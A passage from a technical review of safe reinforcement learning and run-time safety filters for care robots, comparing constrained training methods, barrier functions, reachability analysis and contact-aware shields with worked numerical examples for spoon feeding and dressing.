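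When the backup takes over, SAILR records the episode as having ended there with a penalty. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then uses these records to train the robot to avoid actions that trigger the backup. After training, the robot runs without the critic or the backup. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found far fewer violations during training with SAILR than with standard constrained methods.

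They also prove a bound on the finished policy. For small values of $\sigma + \eta$, it is

$$\text{risk} \le \bar{Q}(\text{start}, \mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ allows for a critic that underestimates danger, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. The same bound, without $\varepsilon$, applies during training while the backup is active. The proof requires designers to know which states are unsafe and to have an accurate enough critic. The bound is only useful if the backup is safe from the starting position, though the proof does not require it to be safe everywhere.

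The denominator makes these conditions hard to meet. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a tolerance of 3 percentage points adds 3 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To add no more than 1 percentage point, the tolerance and the critic's error must total no more than 0.0001. No one has shown that a care robot's critic is this accurate on real people.

SAILR suits training on a physical robot that already has a dependable fallback. In feeding, withdrawing the spoon is often a reasonable fallback, but in dressing, pulling back while a sleeve is caught on a thumb could make things worse. The fallback also limits what the robot can learn. If it withdraws the spoon whenever the spoon comes within a centimetre of the lips, the robot never practises delivering food.

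### Ending the episode at a violation

A simpler method stops the episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit. If every step earns positive reward, the robot loses the remaining reward when the episode stops early, so it learns to avoid violations without a multiplier or a critic. Each episode contains at most one violation. If a violation has a cost of 1, the average cost per episode equals the probability of a violation. A limit on the average cost is therefore also a limit on that probability.

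Ending the episode when the robot breaks a limit can backfire if rewards are negative. In the feeding reward, the robot loses points at every step according to how far the spoon is from the mouth. With a weight of 1 on that term, a robot that holds the spoon half a metre away for all 200 steps loses 100 points. If it swings its elbow into the person's shoulder after 10 steps and the episode ends, it loses about 5. Early in training, when the robot delivers no food, hitting the person would therefore score higher. Designers can prevent this by adding a final penalty larger than any loss the robot could avoid by ending the episode early, or by shifting the rewards so that none is negative.

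Ending the episode when the robot violates a limit doesn't guarantee that violations will stay below any given rate. It suits harms with a clear threshold, after which a real robot would have to stop anyway, but not rubbing or other harms that build up gradually. It also gives the robot no practice at responding to a bad contact, such as by easing a spoon away from a tooth.

### Evidence from harder bodies

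Very little of the evidence for these methods comes from care. Most comes from simulated robots that navigate around obstacles or learn to walk. Other experiments use air hockey, a drone, or healthy adults who hold out small objects. Mulkana and colleagues cite one dressing method that builds force limits into training, but these comparisons don't include it.

Ray and colleagues tested constrained training in Safety Gym, a set of simulated scenes that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding fragile objects, pillars, moving blocks and marked danger zones. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could do something unsafe in 2.5 percent of its steps and still comply.

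The simplest robot, Point, has two controls, one for turning and one for driving. The hardest, Doggo, has 12, three for each of its four legs. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, ten times as many as Point. The table gives each robot's average results over six scenes. Both measures are relative to ordinary PPO, and "excess cost" means cost above the limit.

| Method | Point: reward | Point: excess cost | Doggo: reward | Doggo: excess cost |
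|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

With Doggo, the two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but earned almost no reward. CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more and earned about half the reward of ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO did learn to walk and reach goals, so the body alone wasn't too difficult to control. All three constrained methods failed when the robot had to learn to walk and avoid hazards together. A plausible explanation is that the penalty rises before the robot can walk well enough to earn any reward, so staying put becomes the best option. A feeding robot could fail in a similar way, keeping within its force limit only because it never brings the spoon near the mouth.

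Each result averages only three training runs per scene, and the researchers caution that better tuning might improve any of the methods. Doggo also has to coordinate its legs to move, which a robot arm bolted to a wheelchair doesn't. The Doggo result shows that constrained training can fail on a more complex body, but designers can't use it to predict how well a seven-joint arm would learn.

Zhao and colleagues built GUARD partly because Safety Gym has no arms or drones and simulates contact only in a simple way. GUARD adds arms, drones and several walking robots. Its humanoid has only six controls because its arms are fixed, fewer than the ten on its two-legged walker. The tasks are still moving around, reaching, chasing and defending, and none involves touching a person.

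### Why more dimensions make training harder

A robot with more joints can hurt someone in more ways, and each way turns up less often in the training data. In the earlier example, the robot injures someone once in 100 spoonfuls, at a cost of 2,000 per injury. A batch of 36 episodes has about a 70 percent chance of containing no injury. After such a batch the multiplier falls, although the robot is as dangerous as before. If the next batch contains one injury, the average cost per episode is about 56 and the multiplier jumps, so the penalty depends more on luck than on how the robot behaves.

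Harmful events become even rarer as the robot learns to avoid them. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms which learn only from their latest experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. Once the robot stops hitting the person, its new batches of experience contain no examples of hitting, and later updates can undo what it learned. Algorithms that store old experience, or that learn a model of how the world responds, may need fewer accidents.

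More dimensions also make the cost estimate less accurate. When the simulated person moves as well, each step combines the joint changes of two bodies. The cost is a single number for the whole combination, so when the force jumps, the algorithm needs many similar episodes to separate the effects of the robot's wrist, its elbow and the person's neck. The cost network also has to estimate the danger of combinations that were not in its training data. CPO and SAILR both rely on these estimates, so errors weaken their guarantees as well as the learning.

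Exploration also becomes more dangerous as the number of joints grows. Suppose a random change to any one joint has a 95 percent chance of being harmless, independently of the others. A random step is then harmless 90 percent of the time with two joints, 70 percent with seven and 54 percent with 12. Over ten steps, the seven-joint robot has less than a 3 percent chance of avoiding harm. Real joints aren't independent, and a robot far from the person can move freely, but close to a face the risk grows with the number of joints that move at random.

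### Hard limits in 2025

Wagner and colleagues argue that if any violation is a serious failure, the limit should be zero rather than an allowance such as 25 unsafe steps per episode. With a limit of zero, the multiplier in older methods can rise but never fall, because the number of violations can't be negative. A low starting value may leave the robot unsafe for a long time, and a high one can make it permanently too cautious.

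Until CPO reaches zero cost, most of its updates reduce cost as fast as possible, and it may do this by avoiding any situation where harm could occur. In feeding, the quickest way to reduce force might be to stop approaching the mouth. The robot would then never learn the better solution of approaching and touching gently.

SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible improvement. At each update, it estimates the lowest cost $c_k^*$ that any policy in the trust region could reach, and requires

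$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr)$$

Wagner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.75, so if the current cost is 40 and the best policy within reach would have a cost of 36, the update must bring the cost down to 37 and can use the remaining freedom to gain reward. The algorithm computes one step that improves reward and another that reduces cost, then mixes them in the proportion that meets this condition. The researchers prove that the ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost when the numbers of states and actions are finite. For the practical version, they prove that, with exact gradients, a small enough step reduces cost wherever the gradient gives a direction that reduces it. The step also doesn't lower reward if the cost-reducing part of the mix doesn't work against reward.

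They tested it on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Five are navigation tasks, and in the other two a simulated one-legged hopper or a swimmer must obey a speed limit. Every method trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per task and a limit of zero violations. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

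| Method | Car, circling | Point, reaching goals | Car, reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 |
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 81%, 11 | 79%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.23 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 86%, 7.5 | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 |

SB-TRPO balances safety and usefulness better than the older methods, although CPO and TRPO with a multiplier had fewer unsafe episodes on the goal tasks, where they did almost nothing useful. None of these methods is close to safe enough for care. At 90 spoonfuls a day, a 66 percent safety rate would mean about 31 spoonfuls with a violation, and even 99 percent would mean about one. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

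The older methods were also tested with a limit of 15. On the circling and speed-limit tasks, the robots used up the allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety fell.

### Freer exploration in 2026

A robot that learns near a boundary also needs to be able to move away from it. ATACOM adjusts every action during training so that the robot stays within known limits, but the original version weakens any movement at right angles to a nearby boundary, including movement away from it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version that first calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to the boundary, and leaves the action alone if it wouldn't.

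If a spoon presses on the lip with 9 newtons and the limit is 10, the original method would weaken both a further push and a retreat. The directional version would restrain the push but let the robot retreat at full speed, which is safer and better for learning.

Magliano and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations: a KUKA industrial arm that hits an air hockey puck, a flat arm with three joints that does the same, and a drone that follows a moving target around a pillar. They ran each experiment 15 times with different random starts. In all three, the robot learned faster than with the original method and generally performed better in the end. Violations stayed close to zero but were sometimes higher at the start, when the looser rule let the robot move more. In a variant that learns its limits from data, the directional rule helped when the policy set the flat arm's speed and had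 no clear effect when it set the acceleration.

The KUKA arm is the closest of these robots to a care robot. Its limits concern its own joints, the edges of the table and the height of its links, and the software has precise values for all of them. The safety guarantee assumes a perfect model of the robot and its limits, but the arm still slightly exceeded them because the model left out its motors and low-level controller. A limit on the force on a person's lips would also require a model of where the face is and how soft it is. Designers would choose this method when they have such a model and need safety at every step of training, but they seldom have one for feeding.

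### Limiting force where contact is required

ContactRL, the system that takes small objects from a person's open hand, is closer to care work because the robot has to touch someone. Mulkana and colleagues included force in the reward and compared the result with two constrained methods.

Their policy receives nine numbers (the positions of the gripper and hand, and the gripper's velocity) and outputs three, which set how far the gripper moves along each axis. A separate controller works out the joint angles. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. It also reuses stored experience, so it can learn repeatedly from a rare hard contact. In the simulation, the hand is a flat plate that weighs half a kilogram, and an attempt lasts at most 150 steps.

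The comparison covered 1,000 simulated episodes with the hand in random positions.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pickups | 87% | 33% | 56% |
| Average force on the hand | 9.9 N | 6.1 N | 14.8 N |
| Variation in force | ±14.7 N | ±44.0 N | ±29.6 N |
| Reported rate above 50 N | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |
| Time per pickup | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |

CPO had the lowest average force but by far the most violations, so the average again hides hard blows. ContactRL was as safe as SAC with a multiplier and completed many more pickups, which is some evidence that a well-designed penalty can work better than a formal constraint. But Mulkana and colleagues chose their reward from five versions and describe no similar search for the other two methods. They also report seven violations for CPO, which would be 0.7 percent of 1,000 episodes, so the violation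 rates are doubtful.

When the researchers added random variation to the trained policy's actions, they found that it could not guarantee safety alone. For the real robot, they therefore added a run-time filter that smooths the commands and caps the gripper's kinetic energy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2 \le 0.30\ \text{joules}$$

With a moving mass $m$ of 0.93 kilograms, the maximum speed is about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces it and keeps the direction. The filter runs every four milliseconds and doesn't require retraining.

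Mulkana and colleagues describe the cap as a guarantee that the force stays below 50 newtons, but they chose the value of 0.30 joules by experiment. How much force a given energy produces depends on what the gripper hits. If the contact behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$ and absorbs all the energy $E$, the peak force is

$$F = \sqrt{2Ek}$$

At 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the contact stiffness is under about 4,200 newtons per metre. At a stiffness of 20,000, the force would reach about 110 newtons. An open hand, which is soft and can give way, makes a less stiff contact than a hard tooth or a head that can't move back because it is against a headrest. The cap also doesn't limit a steady push, because a gripper that has stopped against someone has no kinetic energy, however hard its motors press.

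In the 360 real handovers, most peak forces were below 3 newtons and 95 percent were below 7. A cylinder and a screw produced higher forces than a cube, and some participants consistently had higher forces than others. The statistical tests comparing the objects appear to cover eight people rather than the 12 who took part, judging by their degrees of freedom. The filter was active in every trial, so the results don't separate the effect of the training from that of the filter.

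The robot was gentle but often inaccurate. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the movements ended within a centimetre of the target, and the average vertical error was 4.2 centimetres. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between simulation and reality and partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target. During the handovers, participants sometimes moved their hands slightly to help the gripper, but a person who can't move her head couldn't adjust to a misplaced spoon in the same way.

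## Checking each action while the robot moves

Constrained training still leaves some unsafe behaviour in the finished policy, so a care robot also needs a run-time filter that changes or blocks any action that would break a limit. In the controller below the filter, engineers can limit how hard the motors push and how stiffly the arm holds its position.

### Motor limits and compliant control

A cap on each motor's torque keeps working when the camera fails or the policy's output makes no sense. But the cap has to leave enough torque to hold up the arm, so it lets the arm push down harder than it can push up. Suppose a robot's forearm weighs 4 kilograms, lies level and has its centre of mass 30 centimetres from the elbow. Holding it up takes about 12 newton-metres. If the cap is 20 newton-metres and the spoon is 50 centimetres from the elbow, the spoon can push up with at most 16 newtons.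 It can push down with up to 64 newtons, because the arm's weight adds to the motor's torque. Engineers can avoid this difference by calculating the torque that supports the arm and capping only what the motor adds to it.

Compliant control makes the arm give way when something resists it. The most common form, impedance control, calculates the force at the spoon as

$$F = K(x_d - x) - D\dot{x}$$

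where $x_d$ is the position the policy requests, $x$ is the actual position, $K$ is the stiffness and $D$ is the damping. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre instead of the 2,000 in the earlier example, a spoon blocked two centimetres short of its target presses with 4 newtons instead of 40. The cost is accuracy. If the softer arm had to support 20 newtons of someone's forearm, it would sag by 10 centimetres.

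Some controllers therefore change the stiffness during a movement. A feeding robot could keep its arm stiff while it carries food and soften it near the mouth. Zhang and colleagues also describe energy tanks, which track the limited energy the controller has left for pushing. When that energy runs out, a delay or a modelling error can't keep adding force.

On their real robots, Wu and colleagues switch to a compliant controller when food enters the mouth, and trigger an emergency stop if the measured force passes a preset threshold. An emergency stop can end a long push, but it comes too late to prevent the initial impact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which stopping the robot when it detected contact barely reduced the initial peak in force. To reduce that peak, the robot has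 to slow down before it touches the person.

### Proving that the robot can still stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) developed a shield that stops the arm completely before a person comes within its range. At every check, the shield plans one short step towards the policy's goal, followed by a full braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere the robot could be and everywhere the person could be during this plan. If the two regions never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

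The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which the shield treats as safe. After that, every step comes with a braking manoeuvre that the shield has already checked, so the robot always has a safe way to stop.

The shield assumes only that no part of the person's body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a safety standard, and doesn't predict what the person will do. If a spoon approaches at half a metre per second and the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes a quarter of a second. In that time the spoon travels about 6 centimetres and the person's head could move 40 centimetres towards it, so the robot must start to brake about 46 centimetres from the face.

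*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) builds this shield into a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Each action from the policy lasts about 200 milliseconds, and the shield runs every 8 milliseconds during that time. If it ran only once per action, it would have to allow for everything the person might do in those 200 milliseconds, and would stop the robot much more often.

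The eight tasks include reaching, lifting a board with a person, handing over objects and hammering, but none involves bodily care. The simulated people replay recorded human movements, so they move far more than the mostly still people in Assistive Gym, but they can't flinch when a robot touches them. A shield can keep a robot from doing harm without making it any better at the task. In tests on six of the tasks, robots learned to reach and to pick up objects reliably. They had partial success with lifting and with handing an object to a person, and failed at taking an object from a person and at stacking blocks with a person.

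Thumm and colleagues found the stopping rule too restrictive for handovers, which need contact. Their shield therefore has a second mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. This mode would allow feeding, but how quickly depends heavily on how recent the measurements are. If the camera image is 50 milliseconds old, the person's head could have moved 8 centimetres. The robot would have to cover the last 8 centimetres at the slow speed, which would take 16 seconds per spoonful.

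### Slowing a spoon with a barrier function

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually as it nears a limit. It starts from a margin $h(x)$ that is zero or more in safe states, such as the distance rule from Wu and colleagues. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

where $u$ is the action, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The margin $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At $h = 0$ it can't shrink at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

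Suppose a spoon approaches a woman's face, and $d$ is the distance between them. The margin is $h = d - d_{\min}$, with $d_{\min}$ set at 1 centimetre. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ and $\kappa$ at 1 per second, the condition for a still face becomes

$$v \le \kappa\,(d - d_{\min})$$

where $v$ is the spoon's approach speed. If the policy always requests 20 centimetres per second, the filter has the following effect.

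| Distance to the face | Highest speed allowed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 31 cm | 30 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 21 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 11 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 3 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0 | 0 |

The spoon takes about 3 seconds to move from 21 centimetres away to 2. It never gets closer than 1 centimetre, so the woman has to lean forward to eat. If her face moves towards the spoon, this also reduces $h$. If the margin is 10 centimetres and her face approaches at 15 centimetres per second, the spoon has to retreat at 5 centimetres per second.

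Most filters of this kind choose the allowed action closest to the policy's output. If the policy's output would move the spoon forward at 20 centimetres per second and up at 10, and the limit on forward speed is 10, the filter can reduce the forward speed to 10 and leave the upward speed unchanged. When several limits apply at once, the filter finds the closest action by solving a small optimization problem called a quadratic program.

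The guarantee depends on the model of the robot. Wu and colleagues assume that the joints immediately reach whatever speed the filter commands, but a real arm takes time to brake. Their formula for $\dot{h}$ also includes only the robot's movement, not the person's movement between updates. And because their filter limits how far it can change the policy's chosen action, there may be no safe action within that limit if the chosen one is dangerous enough. The robot then needs a separate rule, such as an emergency stop.

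Force is harder to limit this way because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins. Suppose designers set $h = 10 - F$, where $F$ is the force in newtons. In free air the force stays zero however fast the spoon moves, so the filter allows any speed. If the spoon then hits a tooth at 10 centimetres per second and the contact stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre, the force passes 10 newtons in 5 milliseconds. The filter cannot react until contact begins, which is too late to keep the force under the limit.

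### Barrier functions in 130 simulated homes

In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu and colleagues combined barrier functions with a language model. Designers set the hard rules in advance, and the language model adds soft rules that suit the situation, such as not blocking someone's view of the television with the arm. The filter always enforces the hard rules. It can relax the soft ones but incurs a penalty when it does.

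They tested the system in 130 simulated households, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the robot satisfied every rule.

| Scenario | Full system | With perfect perception | Standard barrier filter | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 96.1% | 100.0% | 42.3% | 34.8% |
| Feeding, dining with others | 90.0% | 95.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
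| Cooking near the person | 92.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| Combing, person watching television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 59.8% | 38.4% |
| Combing, person talking to a caregiver | 85.3% | 95.7% | 47.3% | 33.3% |
| Bathing on a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 54.6% | 33.6% |
| Bathing in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% |

Wu and colleagues summarize these results as 82.8 to 96.1 percent, but that range leaves out bathing, the task with the most contact. In bed bathing, the robot broke at least one rule in about a third of the time steps, which would add up to more than three minutes of a ten-minute wash. Perfect perception closed less than a quarter of the gap, so better cameras alone wouldn't fix the problem. The percentages cover both soft and hard rules, so a violation isn't necessarily dangerous, and they don't show how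 many violations concerned safety.

The language model is another source of error. Given perfect information about the scene, it produced about 90 percent of the bathing rules that human annotators thought necessary, and 95 percent of the feeding rules. It takes about two seconds to write the rules, so it writes them only once per skill. The filter takes only 0.15 milliseconds, so it can respond quickly when someone moves, but the model won't add a rule if the situation changes while the robot is giving someone a spoonful of food.

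Wu and colleagues also tried the system on real robots, with five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario. When the robot fed them at a table with others, participants rated it safer and more appropriate with the rules than without. These ratings measure how safe young adults felt, so they can't be used to estimate how often the robot would injure someone frail.

### States from which harm is unavoidable

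A barrier function works only if the robot can always find an action that satisfies it, and a formula that someone writes by hand doesn't ensure this. Reachability analysis instead works out which states leave the robot a way to avoid harm. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative in states that are already harmful, and calculates a value

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\right\}$$

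where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$. The value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V(s)$ is negative, harm will follow whatever the robot does.

For a spoon that moves straight towards a still face at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $b$, the answer is simple:

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A spoon moving at 60 centimetres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 9 centimetres to stop. If it is only 8 centimetres from the person, a collision is already certain. A filter based on $V$ leaves the policy in control until $V$ falls to zero, then switches to the safest action. It intervenes later than the barrier function in the earlier example because it uses the robot's full braking ability.

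This formula covers one direction of movement. For a whole arm, the classic method divides the state space into a grid and calculates $V$ at every point. The state of a seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, seven positions and seven velocities, so a grid with ten points per dimension has $10^{14}$ points. Storing $V$ at four bytes per point would take 400 terabytes. If the person's head has four joints, it adds eight dimensions and brings the total to $10^{22}$ points, or 40 billion terabytes. A computer that updated a billion points per second would need about 28 hours for one pass over the smaller grid and more than 300,000 years for the larger one.

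Even those grids are too coarse to be useful. Ten points over a joint's range of 180 degrees are 20 degrees apart. If the joint is half a metre from the spoon, moving from one point to the next moves the spoon about 17 centimetres, which is too far to distinguish a spoon at the mouth from one at the shoulder.

### Working around the dimensions

A shield can avoid the grid by calculating regions that are larger than necessary but easy to describe. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute exact reachable regions in general, so their shield encloses each robot link and each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The check remains valid because the capsules contain every position the real bodies could reach. However, the robot moves less freely, since it may stop for a collision that could never happen.

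Designers can also filter only the motion of the robot's hand. The position and velocity of a spoon relative to a mouth have six dimensions, so a grid with ten points per dimension has only a million points. But a filter that tracks only the spoon doesn't protect the person from the robot's elbow. It may also output a hand movement that the arm can't make from its current posture.

In a related approach, the policy chooses only a nearby goal position, and a separate planner works out the path. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, used this approach to push boxes around obstacles in Safety Gym. On the two hardest tasks, they reported success rates above 50 percent, about 20 times those of the strongest earlier methods with similar safety. Their planner assumes that obstacles never move and that the robot knows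 which objects it may touch, but neither assumption holds when a robot is dressing someone.

Another option is to train a neural network to estimate $V$ by reinforcement learning. The network needs no grid, but nobody has checked its estimate at every state, so the proof of safety no longer holds. The network is likely to be least accurate in near-accidents, which are rare in its training data.

Since 2025, several groups have learned these values inside a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this approach to harms that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling. People can easily label a picture of a spill, so a classifier learns from labelled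 images which latent states count as failures. A second network then learns $V$ from sequences that the world model generates, without causing more real spills. In one of the paper's simulations, the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for any grid.

When people operated a real robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets, the filter corrected them if they pulled too hard. It reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with a policy trained by imitation, so more than a third remained. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved value would offer assurance only with respect to the training data. If the data contain no coughs, the filter has no basis for judging whether a spoon is safe near someone about to cough.

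Later work made such filters smoother and more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function, so the filter can adjust an action slightly instead of switching abruptly to a backup policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set the constraint with an image while the robot is in use. The filter then avoids situations that resemble the image, using a calibrated threshold to determine what is too similar.

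### What cameras miss

All of these filters depend on an estimate of the person's state. In dressing, cloth covers the arm that the robot has to guide, and in feeding, the robot's own hand often blocks the view of the mouth. The shield in Human-Robot Gym takes the positions and speeds of body parts directly from the simulator. In later work, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues used a motion-tracking system and assumed that its maximum error and delay were known. If the robot's arm hides someone's head for half a second, the head could move 80 centimetres at the assumed top speed. A shield that allowed for this movement would stop the robot every time its arm crossed the camera's view.

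A less obvious problem is that world models can leave out hidden facts altogether. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In an estimation gap, the sensors can't show whether the robot is causing harm now. In a prediction gap, the sensors show the harm once it happens but give too little warning.

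In one experiment, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 degrees. With an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it never failed. A feeding robot would face the same problem with soup that is too hot to eat.

For the second, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake only once. Touch sensors can therefore close some of these gaps, for example by detecting whether an opaque cup is full when the robot lifts it, or a snag under the cloth when the robot pulls a sleeve.

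Kim and colleagues also trained the model with the extra sensor but ran it with the camera alone, and adjusted the filter's threshold to allow for prediction errors. Both changes made the robot safer, but it interrupted harmless movements more often.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) attributes the extra caution to safe and dangerous situations that produce the same latent state. The filter has to treat these situations alike, so it can block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too. A better classifier can't help, because the latent state no longer contains the information needed to tell the situations apart.

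They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block that appeared only in the camera images. They compared three ways to train the filter to detect danger, and set each filter's threshold with conformal calibration. This method scores a set of known dangerous actions and picks a threshold that a new dangerous action has at most a 2 percent chance of passing.

| How the filter learns about danger | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
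|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the ordinary world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Danger labels added to the world model's training | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate image encoder trained only on danger | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded the block, although it was visible in the images. The separate encoder kept the block, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. This filter allowed slightly more contact with walls than the other two. These results come from one maze and one world model, so they are only weak evidence about which design would suit a care robot.

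Each filter accepted about 2 percent of all dangerous actions, as intended, but the first one accepted 15 percent of those that involved the block. In care, a filter could meet its overall target and still accept most of the actions that press a spoon against a tooth. The 2 percent is also an average over calibrations and new actions. If a policy proposed one dangerous action per spoonful and a person ate 90 spoonfuls a day, a filter that met the target exactly would let through almost two dangerous actions a day. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so the 2 percent bound may not hold for the actions a planner proposes.

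### Allowing contact without allowing harm

A filter built to avoid contact stops the robot just as care begins. A robot cannot deliver a spoonful of food if its shield must brake it 46 centimetres from the person's face, and it cannot wash an arm if a barrier function keeps it 1 centimetre from the skin.

A shield can allow the contact that a task needs and still block other contact. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a shield to robots that move food and household objects on a table. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposes a short sequence of actions. The shield predicts where the gripper and the object it carries will go, and allows only the actions that come before the first predicted contact with an obstacle. The object to be picked up and its destination don't count as obstacles. If even the first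 action is unsafe, the gripper backs away a short distance.

They tested the shield in 900 simulated episodes with a model that had already trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations.

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task with no violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| At least one violation | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| No violation, but task unfinished | 22.1% | 68.3% |

The shield prevented most violations, but the robot almost never completed the task in the episodes the shield made safe. This is still a worthwhile trade in care, because missing a spoonful does less harm than hitting someone. The shield was also tested on a real robot, with an obstacle added to a task the model had learned without one. It raised the number of contact-free completions from 0 out of 20 trials to 20 out of 20.

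To allow feeding, this shield would have to exempt the mouth, and it would then place no limit on how hard the spoon presses there. Its retreat is also designed for tables. The gripper moves up and away from the nearest obstacle, so a spoon retreating from the mouth could hit the nose. Speed is another problem, because each round of perception takes about 171 milliseconds, and a head moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 27 centimetres in that time.

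Limits on energy and force allow contact but restrict how hard it can be. The 2024 shield by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues lets the robot touch a person if the kinetic energy of the robot link that could make contact is below an injury threshold for the body part it could hit. The threshold depends on whether the person can move away. In studies they cite, serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free than when it was held in place.

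The shield therefore checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a wall or a table, or between two of its own links. It rules out trapping if the gap is wider than the body part or the robot is moving away from the surface. In a factory, this lets the robot move fast most of the time. In care, people often rest their heads on headrests and their arms on mattresses, so the stricter threshold would apply to much of the work. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, the safe energy is a hundred times lower if the safe speed is ten times lower.

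The proof also assumes that the person doesn't move into a painful contact, but someone who coughs or has a spasm can. The energy limit covers only the impact. Like the cap in ContactRL, it doesn't restrict a steady push from an arm that has stopped moving, so Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues leave that to a separate controller.

With a compliant arm, a filter can limit the steady push by capping the distance between the requested and actual positions:

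$$\lVert x_d - x \rVert \le \frac{F_{\max}}{K}$$

With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 newtons, the requested position can be at most 1 centimetre ahead of the spoon. The filter doesn't need the mouth's position, so it still works when the camera's view is blocked. However, it needs an accurate stiffness value and limits only forces at the spoon. Some dressing systems instead learn to predict the force an action will cause, and reject the action if the predicted force is too high.

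A care robot could use all three kinds of limit during one spoonful: a barrier function to slow the approach, an energy limit for the first touch, and a force limit while the spoon is in the mouth. It would also need a suitable fallback for each stage. In free air the robot can just stop, but if it stops and holds the arm stiffly while the spoon is between someone's teeth, the arm will resist any movement of the person's head. If the person coughs and their head moves forward 3 centimetres, an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pushes back with 60 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 200 pushes back with 6.

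## Training and testing for people the robot has not met

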